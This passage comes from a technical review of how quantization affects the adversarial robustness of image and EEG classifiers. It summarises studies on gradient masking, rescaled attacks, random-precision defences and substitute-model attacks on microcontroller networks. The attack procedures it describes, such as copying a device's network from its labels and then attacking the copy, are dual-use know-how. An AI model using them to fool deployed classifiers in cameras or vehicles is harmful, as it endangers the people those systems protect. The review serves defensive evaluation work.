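For example, suppose that a = 2x, that the network rounds a to the nearest integer q, and that the label changes when q reaches 2. At x = 0.6, a is 1.2 and q is 1. Raising x to 0.76 makes a 1.52 and q 2, which changes the label. The gradient at x = 0.6 does not point toward that input because the slope of q is zero there.

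The straight-through estimator, which makes quantization-aware training possible, also helps the attacker. In the example, it sets ∂q/∂a to 1, so ∂q/∂x becomes 2 and the attacker can tell that raising x raises q. Four steps of 0.04 then bring x to 0.76.

However, the estimator is only a substitute for the true slope and can mislead. Its usual form for binary activations sets the slope to zero wherever a is below −1 or above 1. Suppose a binary unit adds 100 inputs with weights of −1 or 1 and outputs the sign of the sum, which is now 1.3. The estimator gives zero, but changing each input by 0.02 in the right direction lowers the sum by 2, to −0.7, and flips the output.

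An attacker can also ignore the formula and measure the slope, by changing the pixel slightly both ways and comparing the outputs:

slope ≈ ( q(x + h) − q(x − h) ) / 2h.

With h = 0.0001, the estimate is 0 at x = 0.6, because both values round to 1. At x = 0.75, one value rounds to 1 and the other to 2, so the estimate is 5,000. Neither estimate is much use to an attack that relies on the general direction. Measuring over a wider interval, or averaging over many random changes, smooths out the steps.

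Oversized scores can also stop an attack by making its gradients round to zero. A classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The gradient of the usual training error with respect to a score is that class's probability, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. Suppose there are two classes with scores of 120 and 0, and the first is correct. The probability of the wrong class is about 10^−52, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the computer stores zero. The probability of the correct class rounds to 1. Both gradients are then exactly zero, so the attack doesn't change the input, even if every rounding step has a usable slope. Galloway and colleagues found that the scores in one of their plain binary networks were about four times as large as in the scaled or full-precision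 versions.

### Comparing attacks with and without gradients

If masking explains the apparent robustness, an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients should do better than one that does. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) compared the two kinds of attack in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, using colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and pictures of house numbers (SVHN). They trained networks with 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits, quantizing either the weights alone or both weights and activations, and left the first and last layers in full precision.

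Three of their attacks used gradients: the one-step attack, a version that repeats it in small steps, and Carlini–Wagner. The other two only observed outputs. ZOO changes one pixel at a time by a tiny amount, as in the slope formula above. SPSA changes all the pixels at once in random directions and combines many such measurements. The one-step, repeated and SPSA attacks could change each pixel by at most 3 per cent of the brightness range, while Carlini–Wagner and ZOO had no fixed bound and looked for the smallest change that worked. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

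| Network | No attack | One step | Repeated | Carlini–Wagner | SPSA | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 89 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1-bit weights | 88 | 11 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2-bit weights | 88 | 18 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4-bit weights | 88 | 19 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1-bit weights and activations | 79 | 66 | 66 | 11 | 16 | 56 |
| 2-bit weights and activations | 87 | 19 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 83 |
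| 4-bit weights and activations | 88 | 18 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 73 |

Quantizing the weights alone gave no apparent robustness. The one-step attack was slightly less effective at 2 and 4 bits, but SPSA reduced the accuracy of all of these networks to zero. The fully binary network looked robust to the one-step and repeated attacks, as in 2017, but SPSA cut its accuracy from 79 to 16 per cent within the same bound.

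ZOO failed badly against quantized activations, even though it uses no gradients from the network. Bernhard and colleagues attribute this to ZOO's tiny input changes, which either stay on one step of the activation staircase or cross a jump, making its slope estimates either zero or enormous. Someone who tried only ZOO would have concluded that 2-bit activations give excellent protection.

Fully binary networks kept some advantage. On SVHN, SPSA left the binary network with 40 per cent accuracy and the full-precision one with 1 per cent. The Carlini–Wagner attack brought the binary network down to 6 per cent, but needed larger changes, with an average length of 1.02 against 0.64 for the full-precision network. Bernhard and colleagues took this as a sign that the error of binary networks is hard to optimize. The experiment could not distinguish that explanation from a real tolerance for slightly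 larger changes, because both would produce much the same results.

Lin and colleagues found a clearer case of masking when they rebuilt a defence that other researchers had proposed in 2018. The defence combined quantized activations with tanh, an S-shaped function whose slope is close to zero at both ends. Lin and colleagues trained three versions of the classifier ResNet-18 on PGD attacks, two of them with 2-bit activations. They tested each version with a direct PGD attack and with adversarial inputs generated using a separate network.

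| Version | No attack (%) | Direct attack (%) | Transfer attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.5 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| 2 bits with tanh | 81.6 | 71.0 | 61.6 |
| 2 bits with ReLU6 | 79.0 | 48.9 | 59.4 |

With tanh, the direct attack did less damage than the transfer attack, so it must have missed many damaging inputs. Replacing tanh with ReLU6 (ReLU capped at 6) removed both the masking and the apparent gain. The ReLU6 version was slightly less accurate than the full-precision network under direct attack and about six points less accurate under transfer attack, although its clean accuracy was also lower.

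### Rescaling the attack

Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, went further and repaired the gradient. They first confirmed that binary networks looked robust on CIFAR-10 under a standard PGD attack, with 20 steps and a bound of 8 brightness levels out of 255. Then they checked for gradient masking in several ways. Extra steps did not help the attack, as they should when the gradient is informative. Adversarial inputs made on the full-precision network also did more damage than attacking the binary network directly.

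They remedy this by multiplying all the scores by a positive number β before computing the softmax. This keeps the scores in the same order, so the network gives the same answers and the damaging inputs are the same. But it can restore a vanished gradient. In the example with scores of 120 and 0, setting β to 1/40 gives scores of 3 and 0. The wrong class then has a probability of about 0.047, which makes the gradient large enough for the attack to use.

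A very small β would also shrink the gradient, so β has to be chosen carefully. One of their methods measures how strongly the scores respond to the pixels on average and chooses β to bring that response to about 1, while keeping the probability of the correct class at most 0.99. The other tries 100 values of β for each image and picks the one that makes the gradient most sensitive to small changes in the input. The table uses the first method.

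| Network | No attack (%) | PGD, one start (%) | PGD, 20 random starts (%) | Rescaled PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.2 | 27.0 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.7 | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| VGG-16, full precision | 93.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.5 | 47.3 | 38.5 | 0.0 |
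| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.7 | 78.0 | 59.3 | 0.0 |

A single multiplication brought the accuracy of VGG-16 with binary weights and activations down from 78 to 0.01 per cent, within the same bound and with the same number of steps. This is hard to reconcile with any real protection at that bound. It also resolves the question that the SPSA results left open, at least for these networks, by showing that accuracy survived a direct attack because the attack was too weak. Gradient-free attacks would have shown this less clearly, since one of them, Square Attack, left the ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations at 21 per cent.

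Gupta and Ajanthan found strong masking in networks where only the weights were binary, whereas Bernhard and colleagues found none. This is probably because Gupta and Ajanthan quantized every layer, including the last, which allows very large scores. Bernhard and colleagues kept the first and last layers in full precision. Two other results fit this explanation. The scaling factor in the 2017 experiment removed the apparent robustness, and Gupta and Ajanthan saw no masking in binary networks for ImageNet, which ordinary attacks broke completely. Binary networks for ImageNet normally include scaling factors and keep the first and last layers in full precision.

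Their experiments covered only binary networks. They expected the same attack to expose false robustness caused by oversized scores at higher bit widths, but did not test this. For 2 to 4 bits, the evidence comes mainly from Bernhard and colleagues, whose ordinary attacks already brought CIFAR-10 accuracy close to zero.

### Defensive Quantization

Lin and colleagues also tried to make quantization protective. Their method, Defensive Quantization, limits how much disturbances grow from layer to layer, so that they stay small enough for rounding to remove.

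The growth has an upper limit called the Lipschitz constant. If a layer has constant k, two inputs that differ by a distance d produce outputs that differ by at most k·d. The constants of successive layers multiply. A network of 28 layers with a constant of 1.2 each could enlarge a disturbance up to 165 times, while 28 layers with a constant of 1 could not enlarge it at all. Defensive Quantization therefore adds a penalty to the training error,

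(β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where W is a layer's weight matrix, I is the identity matrix, and β here sets the strength of the penalty. If WᵀW equals I, the layer preserves distances and its constant is 1.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with Wide ResNet, a large classifier, and quantized the activations to 1 to 5 bits. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the one-step attack has a bound of 8 brightness levels.

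| Training | Full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attack | 94.8 | 42.0 | 84.9 | 92.8 | 93.9 | 94.7 |
| Ordinary, attacked | 39.3 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 14.1 | 19.0 | 30.2 |
| With penalty, attacked | 49.1 | 51.3 | 50.4 | 51.3 | 49.8 | 51.8 |

Ordinary quantization made the network easier to attack. At 5 bits, it barely lowered clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack by nine points. With the penalty, the quantized networks did slightly better than the full-precision network, so the idea worked in this test. But most of the gain came from the penalty, which raised the full-precision network's accuracy under attack by almost ten points. Quantization added between 0.7 and 2.7 points.

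This modest gain depended on a weak attack. Under PGD with the same bound, accuracy was 1 per cent for the ordinary full-precision network and 4 per cent for the 1-bit network with a stronger penalty. In a transfer attack with PGD, the protected network was less accurate than the ordinary one, at 50 per cent against 64. The method looked more useful when combined with training on PGD attacks, where accuracy under direct PGD rose from 44 to 50 per cent. That comparison changed both the penalty and the rounding, so it cannot show whether rounding contributed.

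Later work has added little support for Defensive Quantization. Song, Fallon and Li (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, tried to reproduce the method and got weaker results than Lin and colleagues had reported. They also found that the penalty required too much computation for deep, wide networks. *Defending with Errors* (2022) compares a 4-bit network labelled Defensive Quantization with hardware designed to multiply inexactly, and reports that the inexact hardware is almost twice as robust to transfer attacks. But the 4-bit network was trained with DoReFa-Net, an ordinary quantization-aware training method, so the comparison provides little evidence about the penalty. Gupta and Ajanthan did not try their rescaled attack on Defensive Quantization.

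### Adversarial training with quantized weights

The most reliable defence in these studies is adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial inputs regenerated as its weights change. Gupta and Ajanthan used it on ResNet-18 with full-precision weights and with three methods of producing binary weights. They attacked each network with PGD, the rescaled versions and two slower attacks. The strongest of these attacks reduced accuracy to 47.2 per cent for the full-precision network and to between 39.3 and 42.1 per cent for the binary-weight networks.

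Without adversarial training, the rescaled attack had reduced the accuracy of both kinds of network to zero, so all the protection came from the training. Binary weights reduced that protection by five to eight points, though some of the loss may reflect lower clean accuracy. A designer who needs binary weights can still keep most of the benefit of adversarial training, even under attacks that broke the earlier defences.

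Rounding a network after adversarial training is riskier. Song and colleagues did this with 3-bit weights on CIFAR-10 and compared the result with other ways of training:

| Training | No attack, before and after rounding (%) | PGD, before and after rounding (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 → 47.9 | 2.2 → 11.1 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 → 19.8 | 66.8 → 17.9 |
| Feedback learning | 93.8 → 90.1 | 4.0 → 5.9 |
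| Feedback learning with nonlinear mapping | 93.8 → 92.2 | 89.5 → 86.9 |

The adversarially trained network lost nearly all its accuracy, even without an attack. The ordinary network's accuracy under PGD rose from 2.2 to 11.1 per cent, but this is weak evidence that rounding made it more robust, because guessing among ten classes gives 10 per cent and the network had also lost half its clean accuracy.

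Feedback learning, the method that Song and colleagues favoured, retrains the network on extra examples that widen the margins between the data and the class boundaries. This kept the network accurate after rounding but gave almost no protection against PGD. The high figures in the last row come from a further step that passes the weights of the last few layers through a curved function after training. Song and colleagues describe this step as gradient masking, and the results of their other tests are consistent with that. The quantized version had 23 per cent accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Under their strongest one-step attack, it had 91 per cent accuracy when the attack was aimed directly and 52 per cent when it was transferred, although they may not have used the same strength for both.

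Song and colleagues also combined adversarial training with quantization-aware training and found this worse than adversarial training alone. Gupta and Ajanthan's binary networks show that the combination can work. Part of the difficulty may be timing. Galloway and colleagues found that a binary network may fail to learn if training introduces strong attacks too early, but if it introduces them too late, the weights by then rarely change sign.

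### Switching precision at random

Adversarial inputs made at one bit width often fail at another, and the most ambitious claim for quantization rests on this observation. Bernhard and colleagues gave two reasons for it: rounding can map the clean and the altered value to the same number, and gradients at different bit widths point in almost unrelated directions. They tried to exploit this with an ensemble of five networks, one at full precision and the others at 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits. The ensemble classified a CIFAR-10 image only when at least four networks gave it the same label. It classified 87 per cent of clean images and got 90 per cent of those right. Of the Carlini–Wagner inputs made on the full-precision network, 60 per cent either failed to fool the ensemble or were left unclassified. Bernhard and colleagues accept that an attacker who knows how the device works could defeat this defence.

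*Double-Win Quant* (2021) introduced a defence in which a single adversarially trained network changes its bit width at random, and claimed that quantized networks could become much more robust than full-precision ones. *2-in-1 Accelerator* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes a method of this kind and a chip design to run it. At each training step, the method picks a random bit width between 4 and 16, makes adversarial inputs at that bit width and updates the weights. When the trained network is in use, the method picks a random bit width for each input. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the possible bit widths but not which one will be picked next.

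On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Fu and colleagues compared this with an adversarially trained network at full precision, using a bound of 8 brightness levels:

| Attack | Full precision (%) | Random precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 82.2 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.2 | 65.2 |
| PGD on the average output of all bit widths | 51.2 | 60.1 |
| AutoAttack | 47.2 | 54.6 |
| Bandits (no gradients) | 59.8 | 71.8 |

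These are better tests than most earlier defences received. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks, and the attack on the average output takes account of the defence. The gain shrank from 14 points under ordinary PGD to about 7 under AutoAttack.

Rounding alone cannot explain the gain. Fu and colleagues found that robustness fell notably when the network used a fixed low precision and the attacker used the same one. The benefit came from the attacker not knowing which precision the network would use, so a chip with a fixed bit width gets none of it. Quantization was an efficient way to get several slightly different networks from one set of weights. *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* describes integer networks with guaranteed robustness, but the guarantee comes from a method based on adding random noise to the input.

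The remaining gain warrants caution for two reasons. First, the attack on the average output did less damage than AutoAttack, and Fu and colleagues did not report combining the two. Second, they gave the attacker only one attempt per image. An altered image that fools the network at 40 per cent of the bit widths has a 92 per cent chance of fooling it at least once in five independent tries. This matters when, for example, a camera sees the same altered road sign in many frames and a single wrong answer can cause harm.

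Gupta and Ajanthan report that Tramèr and colleagues broke a related defence, a group of networks with mixed precision proposed in 2020, within the same year by slightly changing the error that the attack maximizes. That defence did not switch precision at random, so its failure does not settle whether random precision works.

The poor transfer between bit widths is also less general than it first seemed. *Understanding the Interactions between Adversarial Attacks and Neural Network Compression* reports that adversarial inputs do transfer between quantized and full-precision networks, with only a marginal reduction when the numbers have fewer integer bits. *Quantization Aware Attack* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured transfer on ImageNet with a larger bound of 16 brightness levels. Inputs made on a full-precision ResNet-18 fooled that network every time and still fooled its 2-bit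 version 85 per cent of the time.

When the attacker's network had a different architecture from the target, low precision even helped the attack. Inputs made on a 2-bit ResNet-34 fooled ResNet-18 92 to 95 per cent of the time across all bit widths tested, compared with 81 to 90 per cent for inputs made on a full-precision ResNet-34. Yang and colleagues then trained a substitute network at several bit widths at once, which improved transfer further. An attacker who knows neither the architecture nor the bit width of a device can therefore use quantization to build a better attack.

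## Adversarial inputs against quantized models on edge devices

Small devices mostly run 8-bit integer networks, while most of the simulated attacks above targeted 1- to 4-bit networks. Three studies attacked 8-bit networks meant for such devices and reached different conclusions, although their measurements were much more consistent. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, found 8-bit networks generally more robust than full-precision ones. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, reported a weakness specific to quantized hardware. Rehman and Shafique found no difference.

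### Direct attacks on microcontroller networks

Costa and Pinto worked with microcontrollers, cheap single-core chips with too little memory for an ordinary operating system. They used three small convolutional networks. One classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, one detects people in pictures (the Visual Wake Words data), and one recognizes diseases of coffee plants. After training, they quantized each network to 16 bits and to 8 bits.

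Every attack was tuned on the full-precision network and then run with the same settings against the quantized versions. Four of the attacks need only a network's outputs, so they could run directly on the integer networks. ZOO and Square use the class probabilities, while Boundary and GeoDA use only the final label. Square adds random square patches to the image and keeps those that increase the error. Boundary starts from a random image that already gets a wrong label and moves it towards the original image while keeping the label wrong. GeoDA estimates where the nearest class boundary lies and pushes the image across it.

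The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Accuracy, full precision (%) | Accuracy, 8 bits (%) | Length of change, full precision | Length of change, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3 | 87.5 | – | – |
| ZOO | 24.7 | 87.5 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Square, with a limit per pixel | 6.1 | 82.3 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
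| Square, with a limit on length | 47.3 | 67.8 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Boundary | 7.7 | 6.5 | 0.19 | 1.38 |
| GeoDA | 11.0 | 13.0 | 0.77 | 2.08 |

The L∞ version of the Square attack, which limits the change to each pixel, lowered the full-precision network's accuracy by 82.2 points and the 8-bit network's by only 5.2. The Boundary attack lowered them by 80.6 and 81.0 points, respectively. Testing with only one of these attacks would therefore suggest that 8-bit quantization gave either excellent protection or none, depending on the attack chosen.

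However, Square could change each pixel value by roughly 3 brightness levels out of 255, while Boundary had no limit. An image counted as misclassified however much Boundary had altered it. Boundary's largest change to any pixel value averaged about 3 levels on the full-precision network but about 20 on the 8-bit network. The figure of 6.5 per cent is therefore weak evidence about worst-case accuracy within a small bound.

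The attacks made larger changes to images when targeting the 8-bit network, so Costa and Pinto concluded that images lie farther from its class boundaries. That would follow if the attacks had found the smallest changes that work, but Costa and Pinto's own transfer attacks show that smaller changes also work.

### Attacks carried over from the full-precision network

Costa and Pinto attacked the full-precision network, rounded the altered images and gave them to the quantized networks. They did not run gradient-based attacks directly on the quantized networks because their integer format varies the number of bits after the binary point within a single layer, which they argue rules out an exact gradient.

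The next table lists some of these attacks in order of how much they change the image. The second column gives the total change divided by the number of altered pixel values. DeepFool moves an image towards the nearest class boundary and stops once the image crosses it. One of the two Carlini–Wagner attacks minimizes the Euclidean length of the change, and the other minimizes the largest change to any pixel value.

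| Attack on the full-precision network | Average change (brightness levels) | Accuracy, full precision (%) | Accuracy, 8 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, shortest length | 0.2 | 0.0 | 75.7 |
| DeepFool | 0.3 | 6.6 | 78.4 |
| AutoAttack | 0.8 | 7.1 | 9.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner, smallest maximum | 1.1 | 0.0 | 5.6 |
| Square, with a limit per pixel | 2.8 | 6.1 | 29.9 |

Changes of about a quarter of a brightness level did little harm to the 8-bit network. An 8-bit image has no values between two levels, so rounding the input erases most changes of this size. The full-precision network received the altered images unrounded in this test, but saving them as ordinary image files would have erased most of the changes for it too. These attacks also stop just past the class boundary, where a slight difference between two networks can undo them. The 16-bit network rounds far too finely to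 erase such changes, yet it still classified 46 per cent of the DeepFool images correctly.

Most of the protection was gone once the changes reached about one full level. AutoAttack left the full-precision network with 7.1 per cent accuracy and the 8-bit network with 9.8 per cent. The attack did not target the 8-bit network, so a direct gradient-based attack might have lowered its accuracy further.

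The same results explain the high accuracy under the direct Square attack. The 8-bit network was 82.3 per cent accurate when Square attacked it directly, but 29.9 per cent accurate on images that Square had made using the full-precision network. Costa and Pinto recognized this as gradient masking. Square uses no gradients, but it depends on feedback from the network, and it gets none when rounding removes a small change.

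The same lack of feedback probably limited the Boundary attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack with the smallest maximum altered the CIFAR-10 images by an average length of 0.26 and left the 8-bit network with 5.6 per cent accuracy. So for most images there is a damaging change about a fifth as long as those Boundary found. On the coffee plant images, the Carlini–Wagner changes were about a tenth as long as Boundary's (2.42 against 25.56), and the network again lost nearly all its accuracy.

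Costa and Pinto also compared the directions of the gradients, scoring identical directions 1 and unrelated ones 0. The coffee network scored 0.99 at both bit widths. The other two networks scored 0.00, which they took to mean that rounding turns the gradient in an unrelated direction. This is hard to believe at 16 bits, where rounding moves a weight by less than a sixty-thousandth of the largest weight. On CIFAR-10, PGD images made on the full-precision network also damaged the 16-bit version just as much at every attack strength. The gradients may have been unreliable. When Costa and Pinto estimated them by changing pixels slightly, 70 per cent of the values were zero even at full precision, against 88 per cent at 8 bits.

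### Defences after rounding to 8 bits

Costa and Pinto also tested six defences and found that those that worked at full precision still worked after rounding. With adversarial training, their CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 82.2 per cent before rounding and 81.8 per cent at 8 bits. Song and colleagues' adversarially trained network, by contrast, lost nearly all its accuracy when they rounded it to 3 bits. In Costa and Pinto's tests, adversarial training also increased the average length of the DeepFool changes from 0.08 to 0.42. Their network was still far from safe. The version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that minimises the largest change to any pixel cut its accuracy to 2 per cent at full precision and 18 per cent at 8 bits, using changes about two and a half times as long as those it used without adversarial training.

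Another defence, feature squeezing, reduces an image's colour depth and smooths it before classification. It raised the 8-bit network's accuracy under the same Carlini–Wagner attack from 5.6 to 71.4 per cent. But Costa and Pinto reused images made against the undefended network, and an attacker who accounted for the smoothing would probably do better. Feature squeezing also needs a microcontroller with signal-processing or floating-point hardware, whereas adversarial training adds no computation on the device.

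### Attacking through a copy of the network

An outsider rarely has the full-precision original of a network. Huckelberry and colleagues showed that temporary access to the device is enough to make a usable substitute. Their attacker feeds images to the chip in place of the camera and reads the predicted label from an output pin, without seeing any probabilities. The attack has three steps:

1. Send 50,000 images of the kind the network was trained on to the device and record the labels.
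2. Train a larger full-precision network to give the same labels.
3. Attack this copy with PGD or the one-step attack, and give the altered images to the device.

On CIFAR-10, the copies agreed with the 8-bit network on 83 to 84 per cent of images. Huckelberry and colleagues repeated the procedure against a full-precision target. They used 1,000 test images and a bound of 8 brightness levels.

| Target | No attack (%) | One-step attack (%) | PGD (%) |
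|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 bits | 85.3 | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| CIFAR-10, full precision | 84.8 | 51.1 | 40.2 |
| Visual Wake Words, 8 bits | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.7 |
| Visual Wake Words, full precision | 86.5 | 75.5 | 74.4 |

These figures are not evidence of a hardware-specific weakness. PGD lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 47.3 points for the 8-bit network and 44.6 points for the full-precision one. With 1,000 images, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. On Visual Wake Words, the one-step attack did slightly more damage at 8 bits and PGD did slightly more at full precision. Huckelberry and colleagues attribute those small differences to randomness in the attacks, and write that the CIFAR-10 attacks transferred "equally well" to both precisions.

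PGD through the copy was about equally effective at 8 bits and at full precision, but its ranking against Costa and Pinto's direct attacks changed. At 8 bits, it did more damage than ZOO or either version of Square. At full precision, it did less than ZOO or the version of Square that limits the change to each pixel. Huckelberry and colleagues inferred from this that their method exploits something peculiar to quantized hardware. However, the ranking changed because ZOO and Square became much weaker at 8 bits, which masking explains.

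The comparison is also uneven. Huckelberry and colleagues allowed changes of 8 brightness levels per pixel, compared with roughly 3 for that version of Square. They also left out Costa and Pinto's transfer results, in which AutoAttack needed changes of only about one level to bring an 8-bit network below 10 per cent accuracy, though that attack had the advantage of starting from the original full-precision network.

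The method is still a serious practical threat. Huckelberry and colleagues calculated from the measured time per query that collecting the 50,000 labels would take half an hour on the fastest of three microcontroller boards and 3.4 hours on the slowest. The faster version of Square would take 9 to 68 hours. Once the attacker has the copy, they can make more adversarial images without further access to the device.

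On Visual Wake Words, the attack lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy by only 10 to 13 points. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a two-class problem is harder to attack because an image can be pushed across only one class boundary. They also note that a yes-or-no answer gives the copy less to learn from. The copies were indeed less accurate than the target, at 70 to 72 per cent against 86. They agreed with the target about 80 per cent of the time, but guessing would already give about 50.

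Costa and Pinto's results suggest that the poor copies were the main problem. AutoAttack, run on the original full-precision network, cut the accuracy of their 8-bit person detector to 2.2 per cent with changes of about one brightness level. A two-class network can therefore be just as fragile when the attacker has a good copy.

### Brain-wave decoders under matched conditions

Rehman and Shafique made the cleanest comparison of the three, because they compared networks that differed only in precision. They used brain-wave recordings from nine people and trained each network three times. PGD left EEGNet with just under 23 per cent accuracy at both full precision and 8 bits. It reduced ShallowConvNet's accuracy from 57.7 to 42.4 per cent at full precision and from 57.6 to 42.1 per cent at 8 bits.

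Several checks make it unlikely that gradient masking distorted this comparison. Rehman and Shafique measured how well an attack made on one network works against another by

transfer efficiency = (clean accuracy − accuracy under transfer attack) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under direct attack),

where all three accuracies belong to the network under attack. A value of 1 means that the transferred attack does as much damage as the direct one. Masking at 8 bits would have raised the value above 1 for attacks made on the full-precision network, and pushed it well below 1 in the other direction. For EEGNet, the efficiency was 0.994 from full precision to 8 bits and 0.997 in the other direction.

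The gradients of the 8-bit and original networks were also similar. Rehman and Shafique found 0.998 for EEGNet and 0.996 for ShallowConvNet on the same measure for which Costa and Pinto found 0.00. PGD with a limit on each input value uses only the signs of the gradient, and for EEGNet these matched in 98.6 per cent of cases. In a pilot test, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 50 did not lower the average accuracy, so the attack had enough steps. It also began from five random starting points. Every attack relied on gradients, so they could have missed a flaw common to both precisions, but such a flaw would not make the 8-bit network look better than the original.

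They also tested a version of EEGNet with half its weights removed. Its accuracy under direct attack was 23.6 per cent, almost the same as the original's, but attacks transferred less well, with efficiencies of 0.963 and 0.928. A network can thus resist transferred attacks a little better without being any harder to attack directly. This is another reason to treat the DeepFool images that failed to transfer in Costa and Pinto's tests as weak evidence of protection.

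### From simulation to the chip

Rehman and Shafique computed their attacks on a simulated 8-bit network that rounds its numbers but still provides gradients. To see whether the results hold on real hardware, they ran the quantized networks on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor. The simulated and real versions of EEGNet classified 97.4 per cent of clean recordings and 97.8 per cent of adversarial ones the same way. For ShallowConvNet, both figures were about 95 per cent. Accuracy under attack differed between the simulated and real networks by about half a percentage point at most.

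This test used only one of the three training runs and only post-training quantization. The board also used 32-bit floating point for one of EEGNet's convolutions because it had no suitable 8-bit operation. The result therefore supports the simulation but does not cover integer-only chips.

One would expect two 8-bit devices to agree about 95 to 98 per cent of the time. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran the same 8-bit image classifier on several processors with identical step sizes. Pairs of processors that used different routines for integer arithmetic agreed on only 958 to 965 of 1,000 clean images. The full-precision version gave the same answer on all 1,000. Overall accuracy stayed the same because the changed answers cancelled out, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the difference.

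Larger failures can also go unnoticed. One Qualcomm accelerator ignored the step sizes supplied with a network, and accuracy fell from 75 to 0.5 per cent, but the software reported no error. An attack test on one chip is therefore good evidence about another only if both do the arithmetic the same way, and a manufacturer should repeat the test on the exact chip the product will use.

### Noise, poor visibility and unfamiliar scenes

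Robots and vehicles also encounter non-adversarial disturbances, such as sensor noise or poor light. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) tested how well image classifiers handle them when the weights are quantized but the activations are not. The table shows results for DeiT-S, a vision transformer, on clean ImageNet photographs and averaged over four severe corruptions (low contrast and three kinds of noise).

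| Weights | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 79.9 | 34.0 |
| 4 bits | 78.9 | 29.5 |
| 3 bits | 73.6 | 12.1 |
| 2 bits | 4.6 | 0.2 |

At 4 bits the network lost less than one point of accuracy on clean images but more than four on corrupted ones. At 3 bits it lost six points on clean images and 22 on corrupted ones. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues chose these corruptions because they caused the largest losses, so the average loss over all kinds of corruption would be smaller. They saw a similar effect when a network trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons had to classify sketches. Rounding DeiT-S to 4 bits did not change its accuracy on familiar kinds of image but lowered its accuracy on sketches by four points.

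ResNet-50, a convolutional network, lost only 0.15 points under one kind of noise, but the software had apparently left most of its weights unquantized. Its file shrank only from 97.8 to 91.0 megabytes, while that of DeiT-S shrank from 84.2 to 26.2. The small loss therefore does not show that convolutional networks tolerate 4 bits better.

A small trained correction to the last layer of DeiT-S recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 points lost on low-contrast images, but less than half a point for each kind of noise. The same correction raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 7.4 points, far more than the model had lost to quantization, so part of the benefit probably comes from the extra training.

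Models that control robots show smaller losses. In *LoopQ*, Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026) tested four models that turn camera images and spoken-style instructions into movements, comparing quantized and unquantized versions on the same simulated tasks. Some quantized versions showed no significant loss on the standard tasks but succeeded 1.5 to 4.3 percentage points less often when conditions such as lighting, camera position or the arrangement of objects changed. Most of the losses came from two methods designed for robot models and from one model at 4 bits, while plain rounding did as well as more elaborate general methods. They repeated part of the test on a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer for robots, and outcomes on the three processors they used matched in 90 to 99 per cent of trials.

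Under ordinary conditions, a 2-bit model can control a physical robot about as well as a full-precision one. *Quantizing in the Loop* (2026) reports that a 2-bit model controlling a robot arm succeeded in 58 of 75 trials, against 59 at full precision. Two other methods of quantizing to 2 bits succeeded in 49 and 31. These figures are average success rates, and an attacker who searched for the most harmful lighting or camera angle could cause more failures.

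### What remains untested on devices

The three adversarial studies tested only small convolutional classifiers, not vision transformers, object detectors, language models or robot controllers. They covered only 8-bit networks, apart from Costa and Pinto's 16-bit versions. None of them attacked a network with 4 bits or fewer on the hardware meant to run it, although masking was strongest at very low bit widths in simulation. Rehman and Shafique attacked networks that used quantization-aware training, but only in simulation.

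All three studies altered the data after the sensor had recorded it. Huckelberry and colleagues describe stickers that hide a car from a parking camera and printed clothing that defeats a person detector, but they did not test either. A printed pattern has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, so the small digital changes in these experiments cannot show how well one would work against a camera running an 8-bit model.

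## The worst weight deviation in simulated in-memory accelerators

An analog in-memory accelerator can fail on ordinary inputs because its memory cells never hold exactly the intended weights. Yan and colleagues used only simulations to study how far accuracy could fall if these small errors combined in the most damaging way. They kept each error within a limit that write-verify could plausibly enforce.

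### From a cell's tolerance to a bound on each weight

In their model each memory cell stores two bits, and write-verify keeps it within a tolerance t of its target. Errors in the four cells of an 8-bit weight count 1, 4, 16 and 64 times, and those in the two cells of a 4-bit weight count 1 and 4 times. Dividing the largest possible error by the largest integer the weight can hold gives

4 bits: (1 + 4)·t / 15 = t/3

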